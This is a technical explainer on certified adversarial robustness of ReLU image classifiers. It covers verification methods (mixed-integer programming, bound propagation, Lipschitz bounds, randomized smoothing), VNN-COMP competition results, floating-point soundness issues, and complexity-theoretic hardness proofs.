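At x = 0 the lead is 3 and falls at rate 1, so the linear formula gives a distance of 3 to the boundary. A step to x = 3 changes the label, because F(3) = −4, so the distance is at most 3. Beyond x = 1, however, the lead falls at rate 3 and reaches zero at x = 5/3, so the true distance is about 1.67. Knowing only that the lead never changes faster than 3 per unit is enough to prove that the boundary is at least 3/3 = 1 away. Together, the attack and the certificate place the distance between 1 and 3.

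Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the attack-based estimate.

Programs that search for these proofs are called verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a radius within which the label changes. A complete verifier also finds either a proof or a counterexample in every case, if it has enough time. An incomplete one may return "unknown", which means the boundary could lie inside or outside the radius.

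### Mixed-integer programming

The only nonlinear parts of a ReLU network are the ReLUs. Once we fix which of them are on, the network is affine, and looking for an input with another label is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, let the solver choose the on/off pattern as well. For a ReLU with output y, whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and require

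y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. Further constraints describe the affine layers and the allowed perturbations, and require another logit to exceed the original class's logit. The solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. If it minimises the perturbation's size instead, it returns the distance to the boundary in the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm.

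Tjeng and colleagues keep pixels within the permitted range. An attack's upper bound found under this restriction also holds in the full input space, but a certificate might not, because a nearer boundary point may exist outside the range.

The difficulty depends mostly on the number of unstable ReLUs, which can be either on or off within the allowed perturbations. A stable ReLU needs no 0-or-1 variable, while k unstable ones allow up to 2ᵏ patterns. Tjeng and colleagues therefore try to find good values of l and u, starting with a quick, rough method and turning to a slower one only if the sign of z is still uncertain. In a test on handwritten digits with l-infinity changes of up to 0.1, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed l and u for all valid images rather than just those within 0.1 of the original, the average rose to 58 seconds.

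With this method they found the exact robust accuracy of a digit classifier for perturbations of that size. The verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest. It also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. These results depend on most units being stable, which is more likely for small perturbations and for networks trained to make certification easier. All known complete methods still take exponential time in the worst case, and Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that random noise in the weights does not remove this difficulty.

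### Growing a ball through the linear pieces

GeoCert, an algorithm by Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, extends the local affine formula, which is exact only within one linear piece, to the neighbouring pieces. It keeps a queue of facets, the flat faces of the pieces, in order of their distance from x:

1. Put all the facets of the piece that contains x into the queue.
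2. Take out the nearest facet.
3. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the boundary distance.
4. Otherwise, enter the piece on the other side, add that piece's facets to the queue and return to step 2.

In the one-input example, the nearest facet of the first piece is at x = 1, where the slope changes. The label doesn't change there, so the algorithm enters the next piece, finds the decision boundary at x = 5/3 and stops.

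At every stage, the distance from x to the nearest facet in the queue is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary. The straight segment from x to the nearest boundary point crosses only facets that are no farther from x than that point. Until the algorithm reaches that point, the queue must contain one of these facets or the boundary facet itself. The algorithm therefore yields a certificate even if it is interrupted, and running it longer improves the certificate.

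Jordan and colleagues prove that the linear pieces fit together face to face, so each facet borders at most two pieces, and crossing a facet typically switches a single ReLU. GeoCert still has to compute many distances, because a piece can have as many facets as the network has ReLUs. Each distance requires solving a linear program for l-infinity distance or a quadratic program for l2. If an attack has already found a label change at distance U, GeoCert can ignore any facet that lies entirely farther away than U. The method becomes impractical when the ball contains too many pieces, which can happen even when the boundary is close.

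### Propagating bounds

Bound propagation trades exactness for speed. It starts with the range of each input coordinate and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's value. If the resulting lower bound on the difference between the predicted class's score and each other class's score is positive, every input in the starting ranges gets the same label.

The simplest version uses intervals, which ignore how units depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two units, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum y₁ + y₂ is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit between −2 and 2, so it bounds the sum only between −4 and 4. If a class's lead were 3 + y₁ + y₂, its true minimum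 would be 1, but the interval bound would be −1 and the verifier would return "unknown". The excess width tends to multiply from layer to layer.

Linear bounds keep more of the dependence. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the method known as CROWN uses

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. Working back through the layers turns these inequalities into a single linear function of the original input that the lead can never fall below. An extension, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes λ by gradient ascent to raise this bound.

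In another small network, let x lie between −1 and 1, let h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1), and let the lead be 0.25 + h₁ − h₂. On this range h₂ never exceeds h₁, so the lead is always at least 0.25 and the label doesn't change.

Interval arithmetic bounds h₁ and h₂ separately between 0 and 1. It therefore allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at once, which gives a lower bound of −0.75 on the lead. With linear bounds, h₁ ≥ λx and h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2, so the lead is at least 0.25 + λx − (x + 1)/2. The best slope is λ = 0.5, which makes this lower bound −0.25 for every x. This is tighter than the interval bound but still negative, so it doesn't prove that no boundary lies within the radius.

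Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases and computing new bounds for each. Here, splitting on the sign of x is enough. If x is negative, both units are off and the lead is 0.25. If x is positive or zero, h₁ equals x exactly. The input to h₂ then lies between −1 and 1, which lowers the upper bound on h₂ to x, so the lead is still at least 0.25.

| Method | Lower bound on the lead |
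|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.75 |
| Linear bounds, λ = 0 or 1 | −0.75 |
| Linear bounds, λ = 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.25 |

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. The β stands for extra variables that build each split into the linear bounds, so the verifier does not have to solve a separate linear program for every case. It can then process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Given enough splits, the method is complete for ReLU networks, but each split can double the number of cases, and the verifier runs out of time on hard images.

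Memory also limits these methods. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights alone of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs need about 4 GB. They tried two ways of splitting the work between two processors. In the first, they stored the weights in two halves and assembled each layer only when needed. The bounds stayed identical, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. In the second, they divided the computation itself. This nearly halved peak memory but required intervals in some places, and the bounds on a six-layer network shifted by as much as 792. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights does not solve the main memory problem.

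### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance its input moves. If the gap between a class's logit and a rival's is s at x and has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation shorter than s/L can close it. A gap of 1 with Lipschitz constant 2 therefore gives a certified radius of 0.5. With several rivals, the certified radius is the smallest of these ratios. If we know only that each logit has Lipschitz constant L, the gap may have a constant as large as 2L, which halves the certified radius to s/(2L).

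The Lipschitz constant depends on the weights and not on the image, so once it is known, each new certificate takes one pass through the network and a division. The usual upper bound on it is the product of the layers' constants. In l2, the constant of an affine layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer has a constant of at most 1.

The product of the layer constants can be far larger than the network's own constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose the first layer multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 1/3, and after the ReLUs the second layer multiplies the two values by 1/3 and 3. The network outputs max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and its constant is 1. The product is 9, so it gives a radius nine times too small. Each additional pair of such layers would multiply the error by nine.

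Even an exact global constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. In the one-input example it is 3, although the lead falls at rate 1 near x = 0, so the certified radius is 1 instead of 1.67. A constant that holds only within a ball around x can certify a larger radius, but the verifier has to compute it for each image. In practice, Lipschitz certificates work best for networks trained to keep the layer constants small.

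### Randomized smoothing

Exact methods, bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds all need to look inside the network. Randomized smoothing only needs to run it, so it can handle networks of any size and design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier f and define a new one, g. The label g(x) is the one that f returns most often when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ alters every coordinate of x. If f returns this label with probability p > 1/2, then g keeps it within an l2 radius of

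σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to standard deviations of a normal distribution, as in the limit for the sphere. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16.

The worst case in the proof is a half-space with x moving straight towards its edge. Of all the sets of inputs that the noise around x hits with probability p, this one loses the most probability when x moves a given distance. Its edge lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. When the input reaches the edge, half of the noise falls on each side, so the label keeps its majority up to that point. The region of f, whatever its shape, loses no more probability than this half-space, so its label also keeps its majority within that distance.

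The certificate applies to g, and the boundary of f may be much closer to x. Smoothing does not move a flat boundary farther away. If f has a single flat boundary at distance 0.1 from x, then with σ = 0.5 a noisy copy of x stays on the same side as x with probability Φ(0.2), or 58%, and the formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Smoothing helps when the other labels near x occupy thin or scattered regions that most noisy copies miss. It also requires f to recognise very noisy images. On a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 170 times the certified radius of 1.16.

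Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues run f on 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence limit in place of p. If 99,000 copies receive the same label, p is at least about 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.14. Even if all the copies agree, the limit is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Predicting with g also requires sampling, so each prediction is much slower than a single run of f.

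In l-infinity the guarantee weakens as the dimension d grows, because a cube centred on x with corners at l2 distance R extends only R/√d along each coordinate. An l2 radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 5.3 grey levels per pixel value for a CIFAR-10 image, but only about three quarters of a level for the larger photograph. For Gaussian noise, no calculation from p alone can improve this, because the worst-case half-space may face a corner of the cube, and its boundary is then exactly R/√d away in l-infinity. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that other noise distributions have essentially the same problem.

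### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, compares verifiers on the same tasks and on hardware of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit, and the verifier has to prove the property or find a counterexample. In 2025, eight teams submitted verifiers and α,β-CROWN won (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

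It won again in 2026, against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its creators built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

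The overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to success on image classifiers, because nearly a third of the tasks concern a sentence classifier with 30 inputs and others concern small controllers. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the image tasks.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
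| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGG16 is by far the largest of these networks, and its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 coordinates. These tasks show that a verifier can process a network of this size, but they don't measure the network's certified accuracy on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 and transformer tasks leave out images that a basic method can certify, so they are harder than a random sample. The transformers have fewer than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters, but they are also difficult to verify because their attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

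Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This result calls for caution because the designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so the tasks would rarely expose a false proof. ACT received penalties for ten answers on other tasks. Some competition tasks contain hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs, and even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on those tasks.

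### Certified accuracy in 2026

One set of competition tasks uses six convolutional networks trained for high certified accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the tasks and describes the networks as state of the art, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which counts both certified and undecided images as robust.

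| Images and l-infinity size | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
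| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 8/255, the verifier determines the standard network's robust accuracy to within 1.34 percentage points. Better verification could raise the certified accuracy only slightly, because the network fails on most images. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but may still be the more robust of the two, since the verifier left one image in seven undecided.

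Attack-based figures for other networks are much higher. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that keeps about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, roughly twice the best certified figure in the table. That network is far larger and was not trained for certification. It is unknown how much of its accuracy would remain under a perfect attack. A verifier could answer this by determining whether each image has an adversarial example within the radius, but current verifiers are not close to doing that for such a large network at this perturbation size.

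For full-size ImageNet photographs, the strongest certificates come from randomized smoothing in l2. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reached 71% by removing the added noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. Attack-based comparisons on ImageNet usually use l-infinity changes of 4/255. A network from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) keeps about 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at that size.

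The 71% and the 60% are not comparable because the smoothing certificate covers only a small part of the perturbations allowed in the attack. The corners of the l-infinity cube are at an l2 distance of 6.1 from the image, about twelve times the certified radius.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Most certificates apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the network in use is a slightly different function with a slightly different boundary. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, which parallel hardware can change from one run to the next.

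Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, so that their own rounding cannot produce a false proof. The proof then holds for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network can still produce values outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues exploited this difference by building networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of these networks.

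An ordinary network has no such hidden switch, and rounding usually matters only for inputs very near the boundary. The competition must handle these inputs because verifiers search for counterexamples there. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance in the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" that satisfied only the relaxed constraints, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the altered input to satisfy the original limits exactly. If the network's outputs miss the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

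Rounding can also make a certificate wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a two-weight network with logits tx and −tx, where t is tiny. It reports that an existing certifier rounded this network's Lipschitz constant down to 0, which would mean that the logits never change, although the label changes at x = 0. The paper's own certifier, which has a computer-checked proof of correctness, gives a safe bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹².

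A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and wrong ones on 3%. One program computes x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it falls slightly when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

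Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of digits after the point, may solve the problem of rounding error in these proofs. Szász and colleagues note that its rounding error has a known limit, which a proof can take into account.

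## Why exact answers are hard to compute

Complete verifiers for ReLU networks determine whether the label can change within a given radius. All known ones take exponential time in the worst case, and better programming is unlikely to change this, because the problem is as hard as many others for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm. Deciding whether a classification region is connected is probably even harder.

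### Short proofs and limited memory

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. In co-NP, every "no" has such a proof. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size, however long it takes. It includes NP and co-NP.

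A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most researchers think is impossible.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This includes checking whether the label can change within a given l-infinity radius. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the altered input as the short proof of a "yes", without showing that its coordinates need only a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on. Given that list, one can find the input by solving a linear program, and any solvable linear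 program has a solution with few enough digits. Their argument also shows that the problem is easy for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, since there are then few lists to try.

Deciding whether a radius is safe is co-NP-complete. A successful attack gives a short proof that a radius is unsafe, but no known type of short proof works for every safe radius, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

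### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a formula makes the whole formula true. The formula joins clauses with "and", so every clause must be true. Each clause joins up to three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a ReLU network M. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes its output in three steps:

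1. For a variable a with input z, give the literal "a" the value 2z − 1 and the literal "not a" the value 1 − 2z. Replace values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1.
2. Give each clause the sum of its literals' values, or 1 if the sum is larger.
3. Add up the clauses.

Two ReLUs are enough for each of these limits, so the network needs only two hidden layers and 4n + 2m + 1 units after the input.

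The inputs between 0 and 1 form a cube. At a corner, M is the number of clauses the assignment satisfies. At the centre, where every input is 1/2, all literals are 0, and so is M.

Intermediate inputs cannot make M larger than corners can. To see this, round every input above 1/2 to 1 and every other input to 0. Any literal that is false after rounding had the value 0 before rounding. So a clause that is false after rounding contributed 0 to M, and every other clause contributed at most 1. M is therefore at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies.

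To make a classifier, let M be the logit of the label "yes" and let the constant m − 1/2 be the logit of "no". The centre gets the label "no". If some assignment satisfies the formula, M equals m at the corner for that assignment, so that corner is labelled "yes". It lies at l-infinity distance 1/2 from the centre. If no assignment satisfies the formula, M never exceeds m − 1 and the label is "no" everywhere. The label therefore changes within distance 1/2 of the centre exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so an efficient way to decide whether the label changes within that distance would also efficiently decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

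Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays hard if the weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

### An example with two variables

For example, the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b) is true when exactly one of a and b is true. It has two clauses, so the label is "yes" where M exceeds 1.5.

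| Input (a, b) | First clause | Second clause | M | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| (0.875, 0.125) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | tie |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

The "yes" region has two separate pieces, one around (1, 0) and one around (0, 1). Any path between them must cross a line where one of the inputs is 1/2. On such a line, both literals of that variable are 0, so only the other variable contributes. Its two literals can't both be positive, so M is at most 1.

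The centre is at l-infinity distance 0.375 from each piece, and the nearest boundary points are (0.875, 0.125) and (0.125, 0.875). With two variables, one can find this distance by checking four corners. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners, and every known method needs an exponential search for some formulas.

### Approximating the distance

Even an approximate distance, which would often be good enough, can be just as hard to compute if the approximation must be guaranteed. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can return a certified radius and guarantee that the true distance in the l1 norm is at most 0.99 ln n times that radius, where n is the number of ReLUs in the network. P = NP would mean that every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. For 10,000 ReLUs,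 0.99 ln n is about 9.

The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain every item on a list. The l1 norm suits this problem because it adds up the sizes of the changes to the coordinates, much as the size of a cover is found by counting the chosen sets.

A small addition to Wurm's network shows that much rougher approximations are also hard to compute. The addition is an input z₀ that starts at 0 and a new term in M that rises from 0 to m as z₀ goes from 1,000 to 1,001. If the formula can be satisfied, the boundary is still within l-infinity distance 1/2 of the starting point. If it can't, reaching "yes" requires raising z₀ above 1,000. An efficient algorithm that always estimated the distance to within a factor of 1,000 could distinguish these cases and so solve satisfiability. Replacing 1,000 with a large enough number extends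 the argument to any other fixed factor.

### Deciding whether a region is connected

The same network shows that connectedness is hard to decide. Call two satisfying assignments neighbours if they differ in one variable, and let a cluster be a set of satisfying assignments that chains of such single flips link together. Leave out any clause that contains both a variable and its negation, since it is always true. The connected components of the "yes" region then correspond one to one to the clusters, for three reasons:

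1. Every "yes" input is in the same component as the corner it rounds to. That corner satisfies the formula, because M is no larger than the number of clauses satisfied there. On the straight line to the corner no literal's value falls, so M doesn't fall either and the label stays "yes".
2. Neighbouring corners are in the same component. Each clause is true at both ends of the edge between them, so it contains a true literal that doesn't involve the flipped variable. M therefore equals m along the whole edge.
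3. No path in the region leads from one cluster to another. At a "yes" input every clause contributes more than 1/2, since otherwise M could not exceed m − 1/2. The rounded assignment can change only where some inputs equal 1/2. The literals of those variables are 0 there, so the other variables already make every clause true. Flipping the variables at 1/2 one at a time then passes only through satisfying assignments, which all belong to one cluster.

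*The Connectivity of Boolean Satisfiability* (Gopalan, Kolaitis and colleagues, 2009) proves that deciding whether a Boolean formula's satisfying assignments form a single cluster is PSPACE-complete, even with at most three literals per clause. Together with Wurm's network, this theorem implies that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a classification region of a ReLU network is connected, even with only two hidden layers and two classes.

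The 2009 paper's proof encodes a computation with limited memory. Each state of the computer, including its memory contents, becomes a satisfying assignment, and extra variables let each step of the computation happen by flipping one variable at a time. The proof modifies the program so that every state leads either to the accepting state or back to the start. The satisfying assignments then form a single cluster exactly when the program accepts. *Connectivity of Boolean Satisfiability* (2015) discusses mistakes in the 2009 paper, but *The Connectivity of Boolean Satisfiability* (Schwerdtfeger, 2013) restates this theorem and builds on it.

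One reason why connectedness may be harder than a label change is that its natural proof can be enormous. A single input proves that the label can change. To prove that two inputs are in the same component one would show a path, and Gopalan and colleagues construct formulas for which the path is exponentially long. With four variables, the satisfying assignments of their formula are

0000, 0100, 1100, 1101, 1111, 0111, 0011.

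Each assignment differs from the next by one flip and there are no shortcuts, so getting from 0000 to 0011 takes six flips, even though they differ in only two variables. With 100 variables, the two ends still differ in only two, but the path between them takes more than 2⁵⁰ flips. In Wurm's network, this path becomes a connected "yes" region that winds past more than 2⁵⁰ corners of the cube.

Listing the components is also hard, because there can be exponentially many. Twenty copies of the two-variable formula, each with its own variables, give a network with 40 inputs, 241 other units and 2²⁰ (about a million) components. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that deep networks can have exponentially more components than shallow ones.

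Polynomial memory is nevertheless enough to decide connectedness. Bürgisser and Cucker, in *Counting Complexity Classes for Numeric Computations II*, describe Canny's theorem that one can count the components of any set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities in polynomial space. Wurm writes a ReLU network as a short formula made of such equations and inequalities, with the values of all its units as extra coordinates. Those values vary continuously with the input, so the extra coordinates don't change the number of components. Deciding connectedness for ReLU networks is therefore PSPACE-complete.

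Bürgisser and Cucker also prove that counting the holes of any fixed dimension in a set defined by a polynomial equation is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This suggests that an exact test for simple connectedness would be no easier.

### Why a simple shape does not help

Knowing that a region is connected does not make the distance to its boundary easy to compute. In Wurm's classifier, the centre of the cube belongs to the "no" region. Moving straight outwards from the centre never lowers the value of any literal, so M never falls, and the straight segment from the centre to any "no" input stays in the region. The region is therefore connected, and also simply connected, because any loop can shrink to the centre along these segments. Even so, knowing the distance from the centre to the boundary is enough to determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

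The distance is easy to compute if the region is convex and its faces are listed, as with an affine classifier, because the formula for a linear boundary then applies to each face.

Without the list, the distance can be hard to compute even when the region is convex. The maximum-cut problem asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Soltanalian describes a network that adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, using two ReLUs for each edge. Its maximum over the unit cube is the size of the largest cut. Suppose an input is labelled "yes" if the output exceeds k − 1/2, for a positive whole number k, and "no" otherwise. The "no" region is convex because the output is a convex function, and it contains the cube's centre, where the output is 0. The label changes within l-infinity distance 1/2 of the centre exactly when the graph has a cut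 of at least k edges, and deciding whether it does is NP-complete.

The region is hard to handle because it has so many faces. For ten points with an edge between every pair, the network has 90 ReLUs and the "no" region has 10! faces, or about 3.6 million.

Convexity makes this distance easier to approximate. The output grows in proportion to the distance from the centre in any fixed direction, so the boundary distance is (k − 1/2)/(2C), where C is the size of the largest cut. Simple algorithms find a cut at least half as large as the largest, which gives the distance to within a factor of 2. For the star-shaped region of the clause-counting network with the extra input z₀, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance to within any fixed factor unless P = NP.

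### Few inputs and narrow layers

The constructions so far use many inputs. With few inputs, one can check the network's linear pieces one by one. A hidden layer of n ReLUs divides a d-dimensional input space into at most about nᵈ pieces, and each further hidden layer can multiply the number by up to about nᵈ again. For one layer of 100 ReLUs, this bound is about 10,000 pieces with two inputs and 10²⁰ with ten.

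*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can do essentially better at deciding whether a network's output is positive anywhere. The exponent in the running time therefore has to grow with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. The result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes exponential time in the worst case.

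Depth can make verification hard even when a network has few inputs and narrow layers. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four units in every hidden layer, even though layers this narrow restrict the shapes that classification regions can take. For networks of width 6 with smooth activation functions, a version of the problem that tolerates small errors is also NP-complete. If one repeatedly feeds the output of a width-4 network back into it, with no limit on the number of repetitions, no algorithm can always decide whether the network will ever reach a given set of outputs.

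Counting the linear pieces is hard too. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one piece is easy, but counting the pieces exactly is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one piece is NP-hard. Under common assumptions, no efficient algorithm can estimate the number to within an exponential factor. One therefore can't generally predict how long a method that lists all the pieces will run.

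The number of pieces also depends on how a piece is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use, which give counts of 3, 4, 5 or 7 for the same small network with two inputs.

### Noise in the weights

The hard networks need carefully chosen weights, so a little random noise might seem enough to make them easy. In Wurm's network, the largest value of M may differ by only 1 between a formula that can be satisfied and one that can't, and small errors in thousands of weights could hide that difference.

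Soltanalian avoids the problem by starting from formulas in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard. The difference between the networks' largest outputs now grows in proportion to the number of clauses m. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but more slowly if the noise is small. With a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1, the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A complete verifier that was efficient on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

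Wurm considers an adversary who chooses the error in each weight from a small interval. Deciding whether some choice of errors leads to an unsafe output is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification is easy.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems all concern networks built to be difficult. There is no obvious reason why training on photographs would produce a network that encodes a hard formula, and Soltanalian states that the noise theorem does not show that trained networks are usually hard.

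Experience with verifiers partly supports this reply. Katz and colleagues tested their Reluplex algorithm on prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. In the worst case a verifier would have to examine 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, but Reluplex proved several properties of these networks because it could ignore many of the ReLUs. However, Weng and colleagues report that checking one input of a network this size could still take a few hours, and that Reluplex was infeasible even for a small digit classifier.

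Approximation also works much better in practice than the theorems guarantee. On small networks, the radii certified by Weng and colleagues' method were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact distance, and the method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. But large trained networks still can't be certified at the usual perturbation sizes unless they were trained specifically for certification.

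Typical problems can also be hard, as research on random formulas has shown. As the number of clauses per variable grows, the satisfying assignments break up into many clusters shortly before the formula becomes impossible to satisfy. Gopalan and colleagues note that researchers have proved this for clauses of eight literals and conjectured it for three. Standard search algorithms slow down in the same range. In Wurm's network, the "yes" region would break into many components just as a "yes" input became hard to find. Connected regions may therefore be easier to search in typical cases, although connectedness does not guarantee easy search in the worst case.

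The evidence on connectedness in trained networks comes from sampled tests. Fawzi and colleagues found nearly straight paths between photographs, unlike the exponentially long paths in the worst case, but they tested only some pairs.

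## What the geometry means for defences

Fawzi and colleagues found that every adversarial image they tested could be joined to a photograph by a path of images with the same label. A defence that finds the piece of the "puma" region containing real pumas and rejects every other "puma" input would work if adversarial images lay in isolated pockets, but given this result it would reject almost nothing.

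Connectedness doesn't cause the vulnerability either, since a half-space is connected and its boundary can be far from all the data.

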